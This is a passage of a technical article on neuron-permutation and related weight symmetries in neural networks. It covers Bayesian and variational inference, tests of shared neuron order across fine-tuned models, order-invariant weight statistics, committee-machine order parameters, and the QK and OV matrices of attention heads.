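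Niroomand and Wales removed equivalent solutions, but this does not by itself put the neurons of the remaining solutions in matching order. Their method also grouped solutions that high-loss regions separated from the rest. Solutions in the same group may well share a neuron order, which would explain why the method found conserved weights.

Bayesian statistics gives an exact version of the argument. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weight settings instead of a single setting. The distribution chosen before seeing any data is called the prior. Multiplying the prior probability of each setting by the probability that the setting gives to the observed data, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. The standard prior draws every weight independently from the same normal distribution, so reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change it.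 Reordering also leaves the probability of the data unchanged, because that probability depends only on the function the network computes. The posterior must therefore be unchanged too, as Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues point out in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024).

All neurons in a layer therefore have the same posterior distribution, as Laurent and colleagues also conclude, and so the same posterior mean. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the example network's six orderings has posterior probability ⅙. The mean neuron vector is then (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) at every position, which doesn't match any of the three neurons. A network built from three copies of it computes ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂)/3), which again gives 0 at (1, −1).

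At any width, the posterior mean makes all n hidden neurons identical, so together they can do no more than one neuron with a larger outgoing weight. With tanh, sign-flip symmetry makes every neuron vector exactly as probable as its negative, so the posterior mean is zero. Between two hidden layers, both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix are interchangeable, so the posterior mean of the matrix has the same number in every entry. Bayesian methods avoid these problems by averaging the networks' outputs over the posterior to make predictions.

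### What this does to approximate Bayesian inference

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for all but the smallest networks. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, fitted as closely as possible. A common choice, called mean-field, gives each weight an independent normal distribution. This approximation has a single peak, whereas the true posterior has a copy of each peak for every ordering of the neurons.

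A single-peaked distribution could still work well if it fit just one of the copies, which the usual measure of fit is supposed to encourage. Gelberg and colleagues tested this on a target made of two equal normal distributions. When these were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fitted peak ended up halfway between them, even though the fitting started at one of them. For a neural network, the halfway point is the average of two reordered copies, and this average usually computes a worse function.

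Gelberg and colleagues then fitted ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), a network with two trainable weights, to data from α|x|. The two best solutions are (α, −α) and (−α, α), and their midpoint (0, 0) outputs zero for every x. The mean-field approximation settled between the two solutions. Their alternative averages the approximation over all orderings of the neurons during training, and it gave smaller errors, averaging 0.12 instead of 0.18 at α = 0.2. These averages are weak evidence because the errors varied so much between runs, but the plots of the fitted distributions show the difference clearly.

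On handwritten digits, averaging over orderings raised the accuracy of a network with 30 hidden neurons from 95.43% to 95.55%. Networks with five or ten neurons gained at most about 0.04 percentage points. Gelberg and colleagues expected a larger effect in wider networks because they had proved that, as a single hidden layer gets wider, the nearest reordered copy of a weight setting gets closer relative to the setting's total length. This is compatible with the 1/n result because a random reordering moves almost every neuron, while exchanging two typical neurons in a layer of 3,072 changes the weights by only about 4% of their total length. The expected larger effect remains untested in wide networks because their method becomes less stable as the network grows.

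*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) describes another way symmetries can cause harm. Mean-field approximations of wide networks sometimes revert to the prior and ignore the data. Kurle and colleagues compared a mean-field approximation with one that includes all the equivalent copies. Under their conditions, the two make the same predictions, but the mean-field version scores lower on the training objective. This difference disappears when the approximation reverts to the prior, so the objective partly favors ignoring the data. They worked this out in detail for a linear model with a continuous symmetry, so it is less clear how much neuron reordering contributes in practice.

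### Analysing one network at a time

None of this affects someone who studies a single network. Any numbering of the neurons works if it stays the same throughout the analysis, and everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same numbering. A researcher can therefore report that neuron 1,000 in a certain layer responds to a certain kind of text, and others can check the claim. The symmetry does not hinder ordinary training either, because, as Kurle and colleagues note, reaching any one of the equivalent solutions is enough for making predictions.

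A neuron's number is only a label, so consecutive numbers such as 1,000 and 1,001 don't imply that two neurons are related. If a smooth patch in an image of the weight matrix disappears when the rows are reordered, it gives no information about the function the network computes.

### Checkpoints and fine-tunes

The weights of two networks can be compared entry by entry when both networks inherited the same neuron order from a shared starting point. Checkpoints from the same training run normally keep that order, as do fine-tunes (models trained further from an existing base model), because training updates each neuron vector without reordering the neurons.

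When the example network takes a training step on the input (2, −1), the cosine similarity between its weights before and after the step is 0.99, and subtracting them shows which neurons changed and how. If we move the trained network's first neuron to the end, the cosine similarity falls to 0.13 and the subtraction pairs unrelated neurons.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, looked for shared neuron order in 21 published models with the Llama 7B architecture. For each pair of models and each MLP, they matched similar neurons one to one across the two models, using the ungated incoming weights, and tested whether matched neurons tended to have similar positions. In a separate test, they compared the distance between the two models' weights with the distances after 99 random reorderings of the neurons and the residual stream's coordinates. The p-value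 is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models had started from independent random weights.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Starting point | p-value from matching | p-value from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.01 |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.01 |
| Llama 7B (first version) | independent | 0.60 | 0.98 |
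| Amber | independent | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | independent | 0.36 | 0.26 |

All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values in the matching test. Llemma is the most striking case because its developers trained it on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The p-value of 0.01 is the lowest that 99 random reorderings can give, and it means the real distance was smaller than the distance after every reordering.

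These p-values rule out chance, but they do not show that every neuron stayed recognisable. Each of these models has 32 MLPs of 11,008 neurons, so a rank correlation of only 0.1 between matched positions in every layer would give an equally tiny p-value.

Training two networks on the same data does not put their neurons in the same order. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. They compared the models at four points in training, between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. The matching test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, which is no evidence of a common neuron order.

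Laurent and colleagues looked for reordering within single training runs. They sorted the neurons by their largest weights after each step and checked how much the order changed. The order hardly changed in the last phase of training, but it changed a lot in ResNet-18, an image classifier, while the training steps were large. These changes do not mean that neurons exchanged roles, because the order changes whenever one neuron's largest weight overtakes another's, even if both neurons keep their roles.

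### When a shared starting point is not enough

Anyone can shuffle a fine-tuned model's neurons without changing what it computes, for example to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues point out that the tests in the table then fail. A comparison in *SELF* (2025) reports the same weakness in methods that identify a model's origin from the cosine similarity of its raw weights.

Long fine-tuning can also make raw similarity misleading, even if the neurons stay in order. In *SELF*'s experiments, raw cosine similarity missed some heavily fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2, and *REEF* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that weight-based comparisons become unreliable after extensive fine-tuning. The result for Llemma is consistent with this, because Zhu and colleagues tested whether the existing order fits better than chance, which can be true even when the weights have moved too far for a fixed similarity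 threshold to work. After long training, subtracting the base model's weights can still pair the right neurons, but the differences may be too large to interpret as small adjustments to what each neuron did before.

Comparisons involving early checkpoints also require caution. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that matching the neurons of two separate runs by their weights works poorly early in training, possibly because the networks have not yet learned some important features. Even within a single run, where neuron 5 keeps its number, its function early in training may be very different from its function at the end.

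Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it, can break the correspondence completely. If a developer removes some neurons from an MLP, the remaining ones are renumbered, and their indices no longer match those in the original. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues had to match neurons by their behaviour to trace the smaller model's layers back to layers in the larger one.

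## Measurements on weights that ignore neuron order

An observable is a number computed from the weights and meant to reveal what the network has learned. If its value changes when we reorder the neurons, it partly measures their arbitrary numbering. A sound observable F is therefore invariant, meaning it has the same value at every member of the orbit. We can use invariant observables to compare separately trained networks without first putting their neurons in a common order.

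### Testing an observable

Invariance is easy to test numerically by shuffling the neurons, recomputing F and comparing the two values. For example, one could measure how smoothly a layer varies by summing the absolute differences between the outgoing weights of neighbouring neurons. The example network's outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 give 0 + 2 = 2. Moving the first neuron to the end changes their order to 1, −1, 1, which gives 2 + 2 = 4, and this one failure is enough to reject the observable. Passing on a few random orderings does not prove invariance, but the formula for F usually shows whether it holds. Differences in the last few digits don't count, because rounding error depends on the order of addition.

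If an invariant observable has different values at two weight settings, the settings lie in different orbits. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) uses the rank of a matrix (its number of linearly independent rows) in this way. Equal values don't show that two settings lie in the same orbit, because settings from different orbits can have the same rank.

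An observable can pass the test for reordering even if the function does not determine it. For example, the curvature of the loss around a weight setting stays the same under reordering, but it can differ between two settings that compute the same function. A network's accuracy depends only on the function, so it passes the test for every symmetry.

### Sums over neurons

The simplest way to build an order-free observable is to apply any function φ to each neuron vector and add up the results:

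F = Σᵢ φ(wᵢ, bᵢ, aᵢ)

The sum has the same value in every order, for the same reason that the layer's output does. The function φ can return a number, a list or a matrix. Three choices give observables that researchers often use:

- With φ = wᵢwᵢᵀ, the sum is the matrix W₁ᵀW₁. For the example network it is ((2, 1), (1, 2)), where each pair in brackets is a row. The diagonal entries add up the squared weights from each input, and the other entries are positive because one neuron reads both inputs with the same sign.
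- With φ = |aᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖, the sum is the path norm, here 1 + 1 + √2 = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41.
- With φ = aᵢwᵢᵀ, the sum is the product W₂W₁, here (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0).

The same method works for the neurons' values on particular inputs. At (1, −1) the example network's hidden values are 1, 0, 0, and at (1, 1) they are 1, 1, 2, so their inner product is 1 however the neurons are ordered. A table of such inner products for all pairs of inputs is a representational similarity matrix, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with artificial networks. Theiss and colleagues showed that two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, because rescaling, duplicating or adding neurons changes the inner products even though reordering them does not.

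### Sorted lists and layer-wide statistics

Sorting the weights also removes the effect of neuron order. The example network's outgoing weights become −1, 1, 1 however its neurons are ordered. The minimum, median, other percentiles, mean and variance don't depend on neuron order because they can be computed from the sorted list alone.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) used such statistics to predict an image classifier's accuracy without running it. They trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, each with four layers and 4,970 weights and biases. These networks slide small filters over an image, and the filters can be reordered much like hidden neurons. For every layer, the researchers computed the mean, the variance and five percentiles, separately for weights and biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. They then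 fitted several standard prediction methods, and boosted decision trees worked best overall.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain, for networks trained on greyscale photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset.

| Input to the predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| 56 statistics, layer by layer | 0.984 |
| All 4,970 raw weights and biases | 0.970 |
| Length of each layer's weights and biases (8 numbers) | 0.960 |
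| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 0.934 |
| 7 statistics of all the weights together | 0.914 |

The raw weights contain all the information in the statistics, but they gave slightly worse predictions. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the predictors could not learn to sort numbers, and that a predictor with 56 inputs needs fewer training examples than one with 4,970. The raw-weight predictor had become fairly insensitive to order, although they had not built any symmetry into it. Permuting the parameters within one of the convolutional layers changed its predicted accuracy by less than 0.05 on average, while shuffling all the weights across layers changed it by more than 0.11.

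These statistics cannot identify the function a network computes. The six incoming weights of the example network are four ones and two zeros. If we rearrange them into the rows (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0), every layer-wide statistic stays the same, but the network now computes 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which gives 4 at (1, 1) instead of the original's 0. The predictions work because training affects the statistics. Many of the 120,000 networks had learned almost nothing. All biases started at zero, and networks whose biases had spread widely often had high accuracy. Much of the R² may therefore come from separating failed training runs from successful ones.

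Predictors fitted to networks trained on one dataset also worked on networks trained on another, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.80. On much larger image classifiers, the correlation with test accuracy fell to between 0.28 and 0.59. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers mostly moved from fixed statistics to models that take the weights themselves as input and respect their symmetries. The statistics are still a standard baseline, for example in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026).

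### Singular values

Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others. The singular values are the amounts of stretching along the matrix's main perpendicular directions, and they equal the square roots of the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁. A permutation matrix only relabels coordinates, so it changes no lengths. In symbols, PᵀP is the identity, and therefore

(PW₁)ᵀ(PW₁) = W₁ᵀPᵀPW₁ = W₁ᵀW₁

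For the example network, ((2, 1), (1, 2)) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the singular values of W₁ are √3 and 1.

Singular values are especially useful for a matrix W between two hidden layers, where both rows and columns can be reordered. Reordering the neurons changes W to P₂WP₁ᵀ and WᵀW to P₁WᵀWP₁ᵀ. The rows and columns of WᵀW are rearranged, so WᵀW depends on the order of the neurons, but its eigenvalues stay the same, and so do the singular values of W.

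The rows and columns of a weight matrix between two hidden layers can be reordered independently, so a measurement that stays unchanged only when both are reordered together still depends on neuron order. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, studied 10 × 10 weight matrices from 1,000 digit classifiers for each of two ways of choosing the starting weights. They described the matrices with 13 sums of single weights and of products of two weights, including the sum of all entries and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). For simplicity, they assumed that the same reordering applies to both rows and columns. Only five of the 13 sums stay unchanged when rows and columns are reordered independently: the sum of all entries, its square, the sum of squared entries, the sum of squared row totals, and the sum of squared column totals.

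The trace depends on neuron order because the arbitrary numbering of the neurons determines which weights are on the diagonal. Its average over many training runs is still meaningful, but it adds no information to the average sum of all entries. Every entry has the same average, so the average trace is a tenth of that sum. Hirst and Ramgoolam worked with averages of this kind. They found that independent normal distributions are a good description of the weights before training but a poor one afterwards, while a normal distribution fitted to the 13 averages remains a good description.

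### What rescaling changes

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes some measurements that ignore neuron order but not others. The table shows what happens in the example network when the neuron (1, 0, 1) becomes (2, 0, ½).

| Observable | Original | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ᵀW₁ | ((2, 1), (1, 2)) | ((5, 1), (1, 2)) |
| Singular values of W₁ | 1.73 and 1 | 2.30 and 1.30 |
| Sorted outgoing weights | −1, 1, 1 | −1, ½, 1 |
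| Path norm | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| W₂W₁ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The path norm does not change because doubling ‖wᵢ‖ and halving |aᵢ| cancel in their product. It also has a direct connection to weight decay. The smallest value that rescaling can give to a neuron's squared length is 2|aᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖, so twice the path norm is the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach. For the example network this is about 6.83, slightly below its actual value of 7. (With biases, ‖wᵢ‖ has to include bᵢ.)

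Duplicate neurons can still change the path norm. For example, splitting the neuron (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −4) raises it by 8. In a SwiGLU layer, the product ‖aᵢ‖ ‖uᵢ‖ is similarly independent of scale, and remains so when multiplied by any function of the gate weights.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, measured how badly a dependence on scale can affect predictions. They trained 480 small ReLU networks, each of which encodes a picture of one shape by mapping position to brightness. They then trained a linear model to identify which of six kinds of shape a network encodes from statistics of its weights. The model was right on 96.7% of 120 test networks. The researchers then shuffled the neurons and multiplied each one's incoming weights by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16, adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate.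 Accuracy fell to 24.2%, and the model still misclassified every network it had gotten wrong before.

The rescaling must have caused the drop. When Cha and colleagues rescaled every neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had length 1 before computing the statistics, accuracy was 97.5%, and shuffling and rescaling changed no predictions. The random scaling factors were far larger than the differences in scale one would expect between ordinary trained networks, so the drop to 24.2% shows that the statistics depend on scale, but not how often this would mislead anyone in practice.

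Comparing individual predictions is also better than comparing accuracy. In networks that use a sine instead of ReLU, flipping the signs of neurons changed 10.5% of one method's predictions on 10,000 photographs but raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, because the new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

### What order-free measurements lose

The product W₂W₁ passes every test so far, yet it is zero for the example network, whose function is not zero. The reason is again the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. In a ReLU layer without biases it gives

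f(x) − f(−x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ · x) = W₂W₁x

The function therefore fully determines the product, so no rescaling or duplication can change it. However, the product only describes how the outputs at x and −x differ. The example network gives the same output at both, such as 1 at (2, −1) and at (−2, 1), so its product is zero even though the layer does affect the output.

Adding more factors of wᵢ recovers some of this. For the example network, the sum of aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ is ((0, −1), (−1, 0)), which shows that the layer responds to the two inputs in combination. For a ReLU layer, this matrix depends on scale and doesn't fully determine the function, but for a bilinear layer, a similar table of weights does.

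The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ loses information too. The rows (1.22, 1.22), (0.71, −0.71), (0, 0) give the same W₁ᵀW₁ as the example network, up to rounding, and therefore the same singular values. But the two networks' neurons switch on along different lines, so no choice of outgoing weights makes the networks compute the same function. The information is lost because multiplying W₁ on the left by any orthogonal matrix leaves W₁ᵀW₁ unchanged, and orthogonal matrices include rotations as well as permutations.

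Measuring incoming and outgoing weights separately also loses the pairing between them. The network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has the same three incoming rows and the same three outgoing weights as the example network, but it pairs them differently, so it gives 2 at (1, 1) instead of 0.

The unordered collection of neuron vectors keeps each neuron's weights together, so it avoids all of these losses and discards only the order. We can use it to write down the function and compute every order-free observable of the layer.

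Enough sums over neurons determine the weights up to neuron order. If each of n neurons has a single number, the sums of the first n powers of those numbers determine the unordered list. The example network's outgoing weights have power sums 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and again 1. Newton's identities, which are standard formulas, turn these into the polynomial t³ − t² − t + 1 = (t − 1)²(t + 1), whose roots are the weights 1, 1 and −1. When each neuron is a vector, sums over neurons of products of its entries do the same. For a GPT-2 MLP, this would require products of up to 3,072 entries, and there would be far more sums than any computer could store, so anyone using observables in practice has to choose what to leave out.

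Another option is to sort the collection. Cha and colleagues normalised each neuron's scale, then sorted the neuron vectors by first entry, breaking ties by the second and so on. This gives one representative per orbit, but a small change in the weights can change it abruptly. If two neurons have first entries 0.50 and 0.51, a tiny change to either can swap them and move all their other weights to new positions. This may partly explain why a linear model given the sorted weights identified only 71.7% of the shapes, even though those weights determine the function. A model given the networks' outputs at 81 positions identified every shape.

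### Order parameters in the committee machine

Physicists describe a magnet by its magnetisation, a single average over its atoms. They call such a quantity an order parameter if its value distinguishes an ordered phase from a disordered one. In the 1990s, several physicists applied this idea to neural networks whose hidden neurons start out interchangeable.

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher network. Both are soft committee machines, which add up the values of their hidden neurons with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. Fixing these weights rules out sign flips, so reordering is the only symmetry left to consider. The nonlinear function is S-shaped, and the inputs are random numbers with mean zero and variance one. If Jᵢ holds the incoming weights of student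 neuron i and Bₙ those of teacher neuron n, the overlaps are the inner products

Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ · Jₖ, Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ · Bₙ, Tₙₘ = Bₙ · Bₘ

For a large number of inputs, the numbers that enter the nonlinear functions follow a joint normal distribution whose covariances are exactly these overlaps. The student's average error therefore depends on the weights only through them:

error = (1/π) [Σᵢₖ A(Qᵢₖ; Qᵢᵢ, Qₖₖ) + Σₙₘ A(Tₙₘ; Tₙₙ, Tₘₘ) − 2 Σᵢₙ A(Rᵢₙ; Qᵢᵢ, Tₙₙ)]

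where A(c; p, q) = arcsin(c / √((1 + p)(1 + q))). A single overlap such as R₁₂ depends on the numbering of the student's neurons. The error does not, because it adds up all the pairs. Saad and Solla also derived equations for how the overlaps change during training. With three neurons in each network, 15 changing numbers describe the whole process, however many inputs there are.

They solved the equations for a teacher with three neurons whose weight vectors were perpendicular and had length 1. The student soon reached a plateau where its neurons were almost identical. For a small learning rate, every Rᵢₙ was about 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, every Qᵢₖ was about 0.2, and the error stayed near 0.02. Each student neuron was an equal mixture of the three teacher neurons, so the student did no better than a single neuron counted three times.

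The plateau ended because the student's neurons were not exactly identical. Their random starting weights gave each a very slightly larger overlap with one teacher neuron than with the others, and these differences grew. Each student neuron then specialised as its overlap with one teacher neuron rose towards 1 and its overlaps with the other two fell towards 0. The pairing of student and teacher neurons depended on the random start, so there are six possible final tables of overlaps, one for each order of the student's neurons.

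To measure specialisation, researchers usually renumber the student's neurons to match the teacher's, then subtract the average overlap of non-matching pairs from that of matching pairs. Another measure, which doesn't depend on neuron order, is the average over student neurons of Σₙ Rᵢₙ⁴ / (Σₙ Rᵢₙ²)², where Rᵢₙ is the overlap between student neuron i and teacher neuron n. The average is ⅓ on the plateau, where each student neuron overlaps equally with all three teacher neurons, and 1 after full specialisation.

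*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* analyses a related case in which training includes random noise and the weights reach a statistical equilibrium. Specialisation appears only above a critical amount of data. It grows smoothly from zero with two hidden neurons, but appears abruptly with three or more.

### Measuring specialisation without a teacher

Computing the overlaps Rᵢₙ requires the teacher's weights, but the text and images that real networks train on do not come from a known teacher network with a few hidden neurons. The error formula also requires uncorrelated inputs, which are rare in real data.

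The overlaps Qᵢₖ can be computed without the teacher, and they connect order parameters to singular values, because the eigenvalues of the table Q are the squares of the singular values of the student's weight matrix. On the plateau, Q has one eigenvalue of about 0.6 and two near zero. After specialisation, it has three eigenvalues of 1. A researcher could therefore detect specialisation from the singular values alone. Saad and Solla found that the student's neurons become distinct in their overlaps with the teacher before they become distinct in their overlaps with each other, so the singular values would show specialisation with some delay. The singular values at a single moment are also ambiguous, since randomly chosen neurons are nearly perpendicular too and give three nonzero values before any learning.

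A second student can also substitute for the teacher. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* measures specialisation by comparing copies of the student that learned from the same data, subtracting the overlap between non-corresponding neurons from the overlap between corresponding ones. In the theory, one can assume that neuron i in one copy corresponds to neuron i in the other, but in real networks one has to match the neurons first, and a one-to-one match may not exist. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student with four neurons learned from a teacher with two, and its neurons settled into pairs that each imitated the same teacher neuron.

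For large networks, researchers can compare the singular values with those of a random matrix instead. If the entries of a 3,072 × 768 matrix, the size of W₁ in GPT-2 small, are independent with standard deviation s, random matrix theory puts nearly all the singular values between about 27.7s and 83.1s. If some values fall well outside this range, the entries are not independent draws of that kind, which usually means training has added structure. Hirst and Ramgoolam cite studies that found such departures in trained networks and linked them to how well the networks perform on new data. The comparison does not depend on neuron order, but it does not reveal what the structure does. More specific order parameters are easier to define for attention heads, where products of weight matrices have rows and columns with a fixed meaning.

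## Why attention weights are easier to analyse

An attention head has more freedom in its weights than an MLP, because its weights can vary continuously without changing what it computes. It is still easier to analyse, because multiplying its weight matrices together in pairs removes that freedom without any search.

### One head, step by step

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads the residual stream at some positions in the text and adds a vector to the stream at another position. Its query, key and value matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each turn a stream vector into a shorter vector with d_head entries, and its output matrix, W_O, turns a vector of that length back into a stream vector. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, d_head is 64, and each layer has 12 heads.

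Consider a toy head with a two-dimensional stream and d_head = 1. Its query weights are (1, 2), its key weights (3, 1), its value weights (1, 0) and its output weights (0, 2). The text has two positions, with the stream vector y = (1, 0) at position 1 and x = (0, 1) at position 2. The head computes its output at position 2 as follows:

1. The query weights turn x into a query, 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.
2. The key weights turn y and x into the keys 3 and 1.
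3. The head multiplies the query by each key, which gives the scores 6 and 2. (With a larger d_head, a score is the inner product of query and key, divided by √d_head.)
4. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. This gives about 0.982 for position 1 and 0.018 for position 2.
5. The value weights turn y and x into the values 1 and 0. The head averages them, using the softmax results as weights, and gets 0.982.
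6. The output weights turn this number into the vector (0, 1.96), which the head adds to the stream at position 2.

In models like GPT-2, a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions.

### The QK and OV matrices

A score depends on the query and key weights only through their product. Leaving out the division by √d_head, it is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

The QK matrix is the product W_QᵀW_K, which is ((3, 1), (6, 2)) for the toy head. Suppose we double the query weights to (2, 4) and halve the key weights to (1.5, 0.5). The query becomes 4 and the keys become 1.5 and 0.5, but the scores are still 6 and 2, and the QK matrix is unchanged.

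The value and output weights also matter only through their product, the OV matrix W_O W_V, because the head's output is a weighted average of W_O W_V y over the vectors y at the positions it reads from. For the toy head, the OV matrix is ((0, 0), (2, 0)), which doubles the first entry of the source vector and writes the result into the second entry at the destination. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two separable operations. The QK matrix determines which positions the head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes.

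With a larger d_head, the weights have much more freedom than a change of scale. We can replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K for any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M, because

(MW_Q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Similarly, replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the OV matrix unchanged. M and N can rotate, stretch, mix or reorder the head's internal coordinates. In GPT-2 small, M and N each have 64² = 4,096 free entries, so the equivalent settings of a head form an 8,192-dimensional family. Zhao and colleagues list both symmetries in their survey, along with the reordering of heads.

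The QK matrix removes only this freedom. A GPT-2 small head has 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 query and key weights, while the set of 768 × 768 matrices of rank 64 has 64 × (2 × 768 − 64) = 94,208 dimensions. The difference is the 4,096 dimensions of M.

GPT-2's queries, keys and values also have biases. Elhage and colleagues fold biases into the weights by adding a stream dimension that always equals one, so the products can include them. The key bias has no effect in GPT-2, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

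### Why multiplying does not work for an MLP

In an MLP, W₂s(W₁x), the nonlinear function s is applied to each hidden neuron separately, between the two matrices. Rotating W₁'s output mixes the neurons' values before s is applied, so the inverse rotation in W₂ does not cancel it. Multiplying the matrices together loses information; for example, the product W₂W₁ is zero for the example network.

An attention head also contains a nonlinear function, softmax, but it acts only after the dot product has reduced each query-key pair to a single score. The only operation between W_V and W_O is a weighted average over positions, which treats all 64 internal coordinates alike.

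*GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates a language model's internal coordinates so that its weights take fewer bits to store. In attention, a rotation between the value and output weights cancels completely, because W_V absorbs the rotation and W_O absorbs its inverse. When the rotation is placed before an MLP's second matrix, W₂, that matrix can absorb the inverse, but no weight matrix can fully absorb the rotation itself.

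Attention layers also have a permutation symmetry, because each layer adds up its heads' outputs. Each head's QK and OV matrices must stay paired when the heads are reordered, so the layer is an unordered collection of pairs of matrices. The table compares attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small.

| | Attention layer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable units | 12 heads | 3,072 neurons |
| Orderings | 12! ≈ 4.8 × 10⁸ | about 10^9,381 |
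| Continuous freedom inside the layer | 8,192 dimensions per head | none known |
| After multiplying matrices | only head order remains | not applicable |

Matching the heads of one layer to those of another takes 12 × 12 = 144 comparisons, followed by a small assignment problem. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* when they align whole transformers to average them. They treat the two products as the canonical form of a head, so they don't have to find M or N.

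### When two attention layers compute the same function

Reordering the heads and changing their internal coordinates are usually the only changes that leave a multi-head attention layer's function the same. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved this for two layers with the same number of heads, without biases, under three conditions:

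- d_head is no larger than the dimension of the stream.
- Every QK and OV matrix has the highest rank that d_head permits, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same QK matrix.

The two layers then give the same output for every input sequence if and only if we can turn one layer's weights into the other's by reordering its heads and choosing an M and an N for each head.

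The proof resembles Sussmann's argument for tanh neurons. Tran and colleagues first show that heads with different QK matrices are independent, meaning that their outputs can add up to zero for every input only if all their OV matrices are zero. If two layers compute the same function, their difference is a sum of heads that is always zero, so each head in one layer must cancel with a head in the other that has the same QK and OV matrices. Finally, any two factorisations of a rank-64 matrix into a 768 × 64 and a 64 × 768 matrix can differ only by an invertible 64 × 64 matrix.

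The conditions exclude the attention layer's versions of duplicate and dead neurons. If two heads have the same QK matrix, adding any matrix to one head's OV matrix and subtracting it from the other's leaves the layer's output unchanged. If a head's OV matrix is zero, its QK matrix has no effect on the output. Randomly chosen weights meet the conditions with probability 1, but a trained head could come close to breaking them. For example, if its OV matrix is nearly zero, very different QK matrices give nearly the same output.

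The 2025 theorem does not account for how the model represents position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that sinusoidal position encodings don't change the result, because they only add a fixed vector to the layer's input at each position. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2, which adds a learned vector instead. There is therefore a uniqueness theorem for this kind of attention layer, but nobody has proved one for the GELU layers next to it. The attention theorem covers only one layer at a time, and the 2026 paper reports no complete description of the symmetries across a deep model's layers.

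### Reading circuits from the products

Elhage and colleagues used the products to work out how small language models without MLPs choose the next token. The embedding matrix W_E gives each token its starting vector in the stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final stream vector into a score for every possible next token. In a model with one attention layer, two tables then describe each head, apart from the effects of position and normalisation:

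W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E and W_U W_O W_V W_E

The first table lists how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The second lists how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. The rows and columns of both tables are tokens, so a researcher can read an entry without knowing the head's internal coordinates.

Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens (an earlier token, the current token and the next one), which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. The tables also explain some of the models' mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix can only make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix can only make "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

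With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers also need summaries. Many heads copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. A copying head's output table tends to have positive eigenvalues, each of which corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own score. Judged by their eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. This test is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. Calculating the eigenvalues doesn't require the full table, because the nonzero ones are those of the d_head × d_head matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. Changing the head's internal coordinates turns this matrix into N(W_V W_E W_U W_O)N⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

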